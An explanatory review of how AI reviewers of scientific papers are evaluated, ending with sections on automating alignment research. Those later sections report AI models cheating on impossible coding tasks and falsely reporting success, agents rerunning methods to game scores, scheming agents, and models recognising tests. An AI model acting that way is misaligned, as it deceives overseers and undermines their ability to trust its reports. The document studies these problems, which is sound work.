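Only a test that includes human reviewers can show that an AI is better than people at finding planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues tested only AI reviewers, as did Litvak. Zubeldia and colleagues note that two earlier benchmarks, FLAWS (Xi and colleagues, 2025) and a 2025 test by Dycke and Gurevych, included some human evaluation, though they also report that FLAWS had no check for false alarms. But having people check an AI's answers is different from having them review the papers.

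The most striking comparison with human reviewers comes from medicine, where Brian and colleagues released a study in October 2026 that planted methodological errors in reports of clinical trials, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. According to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), 15 AI models reviewed two sets of manuscripts. The first came from an older experiment on human reviewers. The second consisted of trials published in 2026, which the models were less likely to have memorised, and contained the same 14 types of error. Two AI judges marked the reviews against a fixed key.

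People had found about 27% of the errors. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the weakest model found 53% and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% overall and 99% on the newer papers. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

The human figure comes from 2008, when 607 reviewers assessed three trial reports without knowing the errors had been planted. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what is probably the same experiment, in which the manuscripts contained nine significant errors, reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

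A gap of almost 70 points is too large to be luck, and is good evidence that current models notice more of these errors than a typical reviewer mentions. But the gap may overstate the difference in ability. A human reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list the other seven, and the 2008 reviewers were not specifically hunting for errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that instructions alone can multiply a model's detection rate, so a fair comparison would give people and AIs the same instructions. Гоменюк reports no false-alarm rate for either people or AIs.

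Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three people each found 27% of the errors independently, they would together find 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. Reaching 96% would take ten reviewers, and more in practice, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors.

Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that this test has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. That is a fair reason not to generalize from the result to peer review as a whole, but checking whether a trial assigned its patients properly is certainly part of a reviewer's job.

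### Real errors are not planted

A planted error usually contradicts something else in the paper, because the evaluator changes one passage and leaves the rest alone. Real errors are often more consistent with the rest of the paper. An author who uses the wrong formula will probably calculate every table with it and report those results in the abstract. A reviewer can find many planted errors by comparing two passages, but may need to know the subject to find a real one.

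The models found Litvak's first set of errors so easily that he had to make them harder, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. All seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged the omission.

His experience also shows that an evaluator can raise or lower the detection rate by choosing easier or harder errors. A score of 71 out of 100 therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers find 71% of the errors in psychology papers.

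AI reviewers get some of their lowest scores on errors in a paper's reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych altered papers' findings, results or conclusions, and *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several AI reviewers on 115 of the altered papers. The best system, ProReviewer itself, named the error in only 27% of cases. These systems used open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), so a stronger model might have done better. In some of its failures, ProReviewer had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

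Which reviewer does better also depends on the mix of errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical beat Claude Code overall but did worse on numerical errors. If numerical errors made up more than about 60% of real errors, with the other three types equally common, Claude Code would do better overall. Nobody knows the real mix, but Litvak suggests estimating it from what AI reviewers find in ordinary papers. If they catch only 10% of planted errors of some type, each real error of that type they find would represent ten. But this fails for errors that no system finds, and false alarms would inflate the counts.

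Tests on real errors avoid these problems but have no complete answer key. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used AI to look for errors in published AI papers. People can check whether the errors an AI reports are real, but they can't count the ones it missed. Papers retracted for errors would supply some known cases, but only of errors that somebody eventually noticed, and a model may have read about the retractions in its training data.

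For clinical trials, reporting guidelines provide a partial answer key. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on real trial reports, using a standard checklist of what such reports should contain. The models were good at recognising well-reported items but could not reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. This result is much less favourable than the 96% from Brian and colleagues. The models were about a year older than those in that study, which may explain much of the difference, but real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones.

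### Does finding errors predict good judgment?

Most planted errors are local and have a definite correction. They don't test whether a reviewer can tell that an experiment answers the wrong question, that an idea is not new, or that a correct result doesn't matter. Zubeldia and colleagues say that their results don't measure the overall quality of a review.

Skill at finding errors could still be a useful sign of these other abilities, since both require understanding the paper. A little evidence supports this. GPT-5.5 found the most planted errors, followed by Claude and then Gemini, and the 45 scientists ranked criticisms written by slightly older models from the same companies in the same order. But two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

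Other evidence suggests that a reviewer can be good at one part of reviewing and poor at another. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 human reviews but found almost none of the planted errors. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores matched a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, yet it found fewer errors than GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt. Both results may have other explanations, because OpenReviewer-8B is a very small model and the Stanford tool reads only the first 15 pages.

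Success on one set of planted errors may not even carry over to another. According to *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), small models trained on its planted errors became competitive at detecting them. But when Zubeldia and colleagues tested one of these models on their own planted errors, it found less than 3% of them.

In a more direct test, experts would rate the significance of each system's criticisms, and researchers would check whether the systems that found more planted errors also got better ratings. The test should include human reviewers, because the people who found only 27% of the errors in trial reports may still have been good at judging which trials mattered.

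Another approach is to plant errors that take more judgment to find. For *SciReview*, experts inserted plausible conceptual errors with serious consequences into research texts and explained each one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely found all the errors in a text, though the researchers had selected these errors because such models found them difficult.

This brings the test closer to what reviewers do but makes the answer key less certain. Any competent mathematician can confirm that a sign is wrong, but if an expert plants a badly chosen research question, another expert may think it's a good one.

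## Can later events show which reviewer was right?

Another way to judge reviewers is to wait and see what happens to the papers. Other researchers may replicate a result, find an error that leads to a correction or retraction, or build on the work and cite it. An evaluator can compare these events with what the AI and human reviewers said at the time. Unlike planted errors, later events can also show whether an idea mattered.

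### When is a noisy outcome fair?

Later events are noisy evidence of which reviewer was right, since a replication can fail by bad luck and researchers sometimes cite a poor paper hundreds of times. But noise makes a comparison unfair only if it favours one of the reviewers.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, provides a clear example. AI models predicted the results of economics experiments from the plans that researchers had registered in advance. A published result is the true effect plus sampling error, so a forecaster's average squared error against published results is

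average of (forecast − true effect)² + average of (sampling error)²

as long as the sampling error is unrelated to the forecast. The second term is the same for every forecaster. Vivalt estimated it from the published standard errors and subtracted it. For 538 effects in papers released since May 2026, the errors were:

| Forecaster | Error against published results | Error after subtracting sampling noise |
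|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0253 | 0.0162 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0336 | 0.0245 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

Every error falls by 0.0091, so the ranking and the gaps stay the same. The noise still makes small gaps harder to detect without more data.

The condition fails if a model has already seen the results. An AI that had memorized the published numbers would match their sampling errors too, so it would score better than a forecaster who knew the true effects exactly.

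Judging reviewers by later events can also fail for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose that half of 100 findings are real. Reviewer A believes all 50 real findings and 20 of the false ones, while reviewer B rejects all 50 false findings and 20 of the real ones, so each is right 80 times. If replications confirm 80% of the real findings and none of the false ones, A's verdicts match the replications 70 times and B's match 78 times. B scores higher only because the replications also fail to confirm some real findings. Larger replications would reduce this bias towards harsh reviewers, but including more papers in the comparison would not.

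### What happened to the NeurIPS 2014 papers?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often researchers had cited its papers. They covered the 414 accepted papers and the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace. They used the logarithm of the citation counts so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the results.

| Reviewers' average score | Papers | Correlation with citations | Standard error |
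|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Quality | Rejected and traced | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Potential for major impact | Accepted | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Reviewer's confidence | Accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score had no detectable relationship with citations. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

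Some of this contrast would appear even if reviewers were equally good at judging both groups. NeurIPS accepted papers largely because of their scores, so the accepted papers' scores were all fairly high and close together. Narrowing the range of a score weakens its correlation with anything else. If the correlation among all papers is ρ, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation among all papers, then the correlation in the selected group is

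r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

If scores are normally distributed and a conference accepts exactly the top quarter, the standard deviation of scores is about 0.49 times as large among accepted papers as among all papers, and about 0.73 times as large among rejected papers. A correlation of 0.29 among all papers would then fall to 0.15 among the accepted papers and to 0.22 among the rejected ones, which matches the correlation observed for rejected papers.

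The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15. So selection explains a good part of the contrast. Reviewers may also have been worse at ranking the better papers. The evidence for that is not very strong, but that explanation fits the 2021 experiment, in which the two committees barely agreed on the best 3% of papers.

It's odd that confidence predicted citations best, since reviewers were only rating how sure they were of their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use. Reviewers may also be more confident about papers on popular topics, which more people are available to cite.

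### Do AI scores predict citations better?

Studies have reached opposite results on whether AI or human scores correlate more strongly with citations. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), human scores for 126 papers correlated with citations at 0.57, while the best AI method, which scored five papers together, reached 0.38. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), the correlation was 0.14 for human scores and 0.21 for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

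Both comparisons may be unfair, in opposite directions. Human scores help to decide which papers a conference accepts, and acceptance brings readers and citations. Suppose that reviewers scored papers at random, that the conference accepted the top quarter, and that acceptance doubled a paper's citations. If the base-10 logarithm of citations otherwise had a standard deviation of 0.6, the reviewers' scores would correlate with citations at about 0.16, while random AI scores that played no part in the decision would have zero correlation.

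Comparing only accepted papers removes this advantage but also narrows the range of scores. In the study of 126 papers, several AI methods predicted citations mainly by separating likely acceptances from likely rejections rather than by ranking the accepted papers.

The AI may have an advantage from its training data. A paper must be at least five years old to have a five-year citation count, so a recent model may have been trained on many later papers that praise it. Removing the title and authors may not help if the model can identify the paper from its method. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving an old model papers that appeared after its training data ended, but this only tests the old model. Testing a current model fairly on seven-year citations means waiting seven years, and the model will probably be out of use by then.

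The study of 126 papers also found that the best AI method still correlated with citations at 0.30 after controlling for the average human score. The researchers take this as a sign that scoring papers together picks up something about impact that the human score misses. But the human average is noisy, so controlling for it doesn't fully control for the judgment that reviewers share. The AI's scores correlated with the human average at 0.24. If they had only that shared judgment in common with citations, and the human average had a reliability of R, the AI's expected correlation with citations would be

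0.24 × 0.57 / R

This is about 0.27 if R is 0.5 and about 0.20 if R is 0.7. The actual figure was 0.38, so the AI may have found something extra, though less than one would infer from the 0.30.

The extra information could also be about which topics are fashionable. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI reviewer to predict citations instead of imitating human reviewers. They tested it on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, its scores correlated with citations at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for human ratings. This shows that an AI can learn to predict citations quite well, but the human reviewers weren't trying to predict them. A system that learned which topics were about to become popular would do well on this test even if it couldn't find any errors. Rasool and colleagues call citations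 a noisy proxy and present the score as an optional flag for editors.

### Predicting results before they are known

Experimental results arrive sooner than citations and depend less on fashion. Forecasts of those results can be scored without asking reviewers for their opinion. Forecasting differs from reviewing, because a reviewer sees the results and has to judge whether they support the claims, but both require some sense of what is likely to be true.

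Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed people and AI models two versions of an abstract from a recent neuroscience paper, the original and one with a different result. Across 200 pairs, 15 language models picked the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 human experts. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about the topic reached 66%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods.

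The models also agreed more with each other than with the human experts about which pairs were difficult. Their difficulty rankings correlated at 0.75 with each other but only 0.15 with the experts' rankings. The scores of different AI reviewers show a similar pattern, but in this test the answers can be checked against the published results, and the models were right more often than the experts. However, a model could also do well by learning what kinds of results get published.

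Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a task closer to machine-learning reviewing. They gave language models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1, after extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs and with a tool for finding related papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Models without this extra training did no better than guessing.

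Wen and colleagues also asked 25 experts to judge 45 harder pairs about language models, with five experts for each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the AI's lead could be luck.

The experts agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counted towards that majority, which raises the rate. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 68.8% of the time, because a person is in the minority only when at least three of the other four disagree with them. So the experts agreed slightly more often than coin flippers would, and were right about as often as coin flippers would be.

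In social science, the best AI forecasts have been roughly as accurate as those of groups of people. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 469 effects were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained accurate for studies that were not public when its training data ended. But they systematically overestimated the size of the effects. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for one large experiment, the correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts.

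Newer models have mostly been tested without human competitors. No economists made forecasts for Vivalt's full sample of 1,459 effects from 36 papers, though the models clearly beat simple rules, such as predicting the average effect in the other papers. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how 269 proposed changes would affect the performance of machine-learning systems. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time and explained about half of the variance in outcomes. These experiments could easily include human experts, and because the training runs are new, no forecaster could have memorised the results.

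### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replication is closer to what a reviewer is supposed to judge, because the forecaster sees the original paper and its results. People aren't very good at forecasting it. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) scores prediction markets, in which researchers bet on whether findings will replicate, by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure). The markets were too optimistic and scored 0.220. Always answering 50% would score 0.250, and a simple statistical measure scored 0.216. An AI reviewer that beat human forecasters here would also need to beat that measure before anyone credited it with judgment.

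Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran a comparison with a good design but very few papers. In 2023 they set up markets on replications whose results were not yet public. For 15 findings, one market had only human traders and another had only trading algorithms. The average gap between the final price and the outcome was:

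| Field (five findings each) | Human traders | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Psychology | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Sociology | 0.54 | 0.47 |

A price of 50% for every finding would give 0.50, so neither group did well. The algorithms, which were not language models, predicted that all 30 findings in the wider study would probably replicate, and 17 did. Five findings per field are too few to show who was better, but the same design with current AI reviewers and a few hundred findings would be informative.

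Replications are slow and expensive, so some evaluators may prefer to reanalyse the original data. AI can now do much of this. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had an AI system reanalyse 180 published studies. Where human reanalyses also existed, the AI reached the original study's conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans did in 83%. This doesn't show that the AI was more often right, because an AI that tended to find whatever the paper claimed would also score highly, and would be a poor way to discover which papers were wrong. If a similar model had reviewed the papers, both might also miss the same errors.

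### What did the ICLR 2025 trial test?

The studies so far compare predictions with outcomes. To learn whether AI reviewing changes the outcomes, researchers need to assign it at random. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial inside a real conference. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive private AI feedback before the papers' authors saw the reviews.

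The AI commented on the reviews instead of reviewing the papers. It prompted reviewers to make vague comments more specific, pointed to parts of the paper that might already answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. For example, when a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model, the AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and only they and the program chairs could see it.

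Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Most of the other reviews selected for feedback didn't need any. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to the average review. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but it could also just mean more work.

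This is good evidence that AI feedback leads some reviewers to write clearer, more specific reviews. The evidence that it affects acceptance decisions is much weaker. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that is not statistically significant (95% interval roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points). The trial did not measure whether ICLR accepted better papers or whether the papers became more accurate.

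The ICLR trial assigned whole papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback, so researchers could still check samples of papers from each group for errors. Any difference between the groups would probably be small, though, because most reviewers who got feedback didn't revise their reviews.

A second trial gave AI feedback directly to authors. In 2024, Wang, Liang and colleagues randomly divided 31,020 preprints into two groups and emailed authors in one group feedback on their papers (*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, 2026). Within a month, these authors had posted 12.55% more revisions than the control group. This amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers, because few authors revise a preprint in any given month. The control group received no email, so some of the increase may have come from reminding authors about their papers. Wang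 and colleagues measured revisions and later AI use, but not whether the revised papers were more correct.

### A trial that measures correctness

The missing trial would compare AI review with human review and then check the papers. It could work like this:

1. A conference randomly assigns each consenting paper to AI reviews or human reviews, and sends them to the authors in the same format.
2. The authors revise their papers and post the final versions, even if the conference rejects them.
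3. Checkers who don't know the assignment test each paper's main claim by a method fixed in advance, such as rerunning the code, checking the proof or repeating the experiment.
4. The researchers compare the share of papers in each group whose main claim fails.

If the main claim were wrong in 20% of papers after human review and 15% after AI review, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 900 papers per group. If the checkers missed half of the errors in both groups, the measured rates would drop to 10% and 7.5%, and the trial would need about 2,000 papers per group. NeurIPS and ICLR have run experiments on a similar number of papers, but checking the main claim of each paper would make this trial expensive.

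Retractions would be much easier to count, but they are far too rare. If journals retracted one paper in 500 after human review and a quarter fewer after AI review, a trial would need about 110,000 papers per group to detect the difference. Famous papers also get more scrutiny, so their errors are more likely to lead to retractions.

The same checks could test verdicts. Before step 1, an AI and a group of human reviewers would each record a verdict on every paper's main claim. Neither the authors nor the conference would see these verdicts, so the verdicts could not influence the outcome, and the AI could not know the outcome in advance. The conference could also accept some borderline papers by lottery to measure how much acceptance itself adds to citations.

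The trial should measure both whether claims hold up and how much the surviving ones matter, because authors can make a claim safer by weakening it. If AI reviewers persuaded everyone to replace "our method improves reasoning" with "our method improves scores on these three benchmarks", fewer claims would fail, but the papers might be less useful. Citations could help measure significance after several years, but until then the researchers would have to ask experts, who often disagree about it.

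## Does the same problem affect plans to automate alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended. It may need a lot of skilled work in a short time, and few people can do it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, therefore proposed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that people could build an AI system to help them find better alignment techniques, then use those techniques on its successors, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the idea in 2025, focusing on AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

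*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan as a chain. It starts with Agent 0, an AI agent that people have confirmed is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 0 and human researchers gather evidence about Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on.

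Early in the chain, people choose the research directions and write the assessments, while the agents run experiments. Later, the agents propose the directions and write the assessments, and people judge the results, much as a funder judges the research it has paid for. AI systems may eventually do much of the judging too.

So every link depends on somebody being able to tell a good assessment from a bad one. Defenders of the plan often say it's easier to evaluate research than to produce it. Leike makes this claim in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* about academic research in general, including alignment research. It seems likely to be true on average, but the plan also needs the approved proposals to work. Suppose that 1% of an AI's proposals would work, and that human judges approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would approve nine good ones and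 about 50 bad ones. Most of the approved proposals would fail, even though judging would be far easier than inventing. Rejecting good proposals does little harm because an AI can produce more, but a single bad approval could put a dangerous system into use.

A criticism is also easier to check than a claim that a study has no serious problems. If an AI reviewer reports that a study lacks a control group, a researcher can check whether it has one. To confirm that the study has no serious problems, the researcher would have to review all of it again.

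### Why alignment lacks an answer key

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture shows a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where human judgment is also systematically flawed.

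One of these tasks is deciding what a safety test measures. Researchers can't put a very capable AI in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal workings, or experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a stand-in predicts the AI's behavior in the real world. Researchers trying to make AI more capable have less of this problem, because they can usually measure the ability they want, change the training and measure again.

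Another is combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, but that all rest on the same assumption about how such agents work. A calculation shows how much this can matter (the numbers are invented). Before reading the papers, we think there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, so the odds are 0.25 to 1. A harmless agent passes every test, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the ten tests are independent, the odds after ten passes are

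0.25 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.00024

or about one in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming agent passes all ten tests. The odds are then

0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

or about one in 41. The risk is 100 times higher, although no individual paper contains a mistake. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

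In most sciences, later work corrects poor judgment. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called aether. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe version of this process. If an assessment of an AI's safety is too optimistic, the error may come to light when the deployed AI causes a catastrophe. Researchers can still wait to see whether smaller claims hold up, but they can't safely do this with the claim that an AI is safe to deploy.

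They see two ways to train agents for such work, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train an agent on similar tasks that have known answers, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. But they would need to evaluate the harder task to find out whether it had. Developers could also break a hard judgment into easier ones for people to check, an approach called scalable oversight. Experts would still disagree on some of the easier judgments, and no existing method combines correlated probabilities well.

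### Are errors in AI-generated research harder to spot?

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI-generated research will be worse in this respect, partly because of optimisation pressure. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are the ones that people miss.

Reviewers' detection rate can fall even while fewer errors get past them, so this argument shows less than it first seems to. Suppose that a body of research contains 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 92 of the 120 and miss 28. If training removes every obvious error, they catch two of the remaining 20 and miss 18. Their detection rate falls from 77% to 10%, but they miss 10 fewer errors. For them to miss more errors than before, training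 would also have to create at least 12 new subtle ones. That could happen, because a persuasive bad argument earns the same approval as a sound one and may be easier to produce.

Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence of behaviour like this from tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

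AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could also recognise a test from clues that no reviewer would see.

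Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to repeat one another's mistakes, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read. These two points seem the strongest because they don't depend on what future AI can do. AI reviewers from different companies already agree with each other more than you'd expect from how much they agree with humans. Bowkis and colleagues' last reason, that the alignment of very advanced AI may depend on arguments people can't follow at all, is more speculative. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands, but it can't check in the same way whether an honesty test measures honesty.

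### Random disagreement and shared error

The NeurIPS experiments show that experts often can't agree about research, which is a different problem from shared error. Either problem can be severe when the other is mild, so the experiments don't support the argument above.

Suppose that each reviewer notices the flaw in half of all flawed safety studies. The value of extra reviewers depends on why they miss the other half (the numbers are again invented):

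| Why reviewers miss flaws | Two reviewers agree | All five reviewers miss the flaw | All fifty miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 50% | 3% | about 0% |
| Nobody can see a fifth of the flaws, and chance decides the rest | 63% | 21% | 20% |
| Everybody sees half of the flaws and nobody sees the others | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The individual reviewers are equally good in all three rows. Those in the top row agree only half the time, and a panel of five misses almost nothing. When reviewers agree perfectly, as in the bottom row, adding forty-nine more to the first doesn't improve the assessment. A developer who took high agreement as a sign of a trustworthy assessment would choose the bottom row's panel, which is the worst of the three.

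Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on people making the same mistakes when they judge alignment research. If their judgments were merely noisy, a developer could average out the noise by asking more people. The consistency experiments mostly show noise, so they establish that reviewing research is fuzzy, but not that it is hard to supervise in Bowkis and colleagues' sense.

Low agreement limits how much shared bias a single score can contain. At ICLR's first-round correlation of about 0.2, shared bias can account for at most a fifth of the variation in individual scores. But if the scores of 16 such reviewers were averaged, what the reviewers have in common would account for 80% of the variation in the averages, and nobody knows how much of that is bias.

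Other evidence from peer review does point to shared error, such as the inserted flaw that 78 of 79 reviews missed and the apparent bias towards prestigious universities. It supports Bowkis and colleagues more directly than the "half of accepted papers" figure does. But none of it is about alignment research, and a planted error that most reviewers miss may still be obvious to anyone who looks for it.

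### How much of alignment research is ordinary science?

Carlsmith is more optimistic about much of the work. He argues that a lot of alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve many of the evaluation problems, because they want AI that can do good science in general. He worries more about research that neither experiments nor formal methods can test, which looks more like philosophy or forecasting. Relativity, deep as it was, would not fall into this category, because it made predictions that physicists could check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that AI can reach the level of top human alignment researchers without major advances in untestable research.

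This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks all alignment research is hopelessly fuzzy, but peer review suggests a qualification. Machine learning advanced very quickly during the years in which NeurIPS committees disagreed on about half of their acceptances. The field didn't need reviewers to be right, because other researchers tried the methods and kept the ones that worked. The decent record comes from that whole process, and reviewers alone have a much weaker one. An alignment technique that people can safely try will benefit from the same process, but a decision about whether to deploy a new system has to rely more on judgment beforehand.

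Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less about ordinary experiments than about how far a developer can get with them. Carlsmith's comparison with other sciences mostly holds if a series of small, testable steps is enough to reach a safe and very capable research agent. But a good record on earlier steps is weak evidence about any step that requires judging how an agent would behave in situations that nobody can safely test.

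### Automated researchers with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested as much of automated alignment research as they could. The work came out of an Anthropic research program. They picked ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and chose small open models that showed them. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could see how earlier attempts had scored.

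The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. This makes it harder to win by exploiting a single test.

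On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, and reduced the bad behaviour in most of the open-ended conversations that another AI conducted. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

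Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would still be more than 2.5 standard errors above their true score. The hidden benchmark is better evidence, since luck on the visible benchmarks shouldn't carry over to it.

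They contrast their approach with the work that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. That is true of each individual attempt, and using a benchmark removes the random disagreement between judges. But people chose the benchmarks, after inspecting roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one. If they misjudged what a benchmark measures, the same mistake would affect every method that the agents optimised against it.

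The check on general ability is a small example. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's performance on three standard tests. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report this, and say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Somebody still has to decide whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

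Claude models also proposed the methods, looked for cheating in the code, and conducted and graded the open-ended conversations, although some of these jobs should serve as checks on the others. The cheating monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. There may be few other cases, or Claude may have missed some because it is bad at noticing them in its own work.

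In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an AI-run behaviour test, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the closest thing so far to one link in Bowkis and colleagues' chain. It shows that an AI can raise a stronger model's alignment score quickly and cheaply. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at such tests.

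Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Another version of their paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops "reliably" and describes the finding more accurately.

### Two agent-written papers that experts rejected

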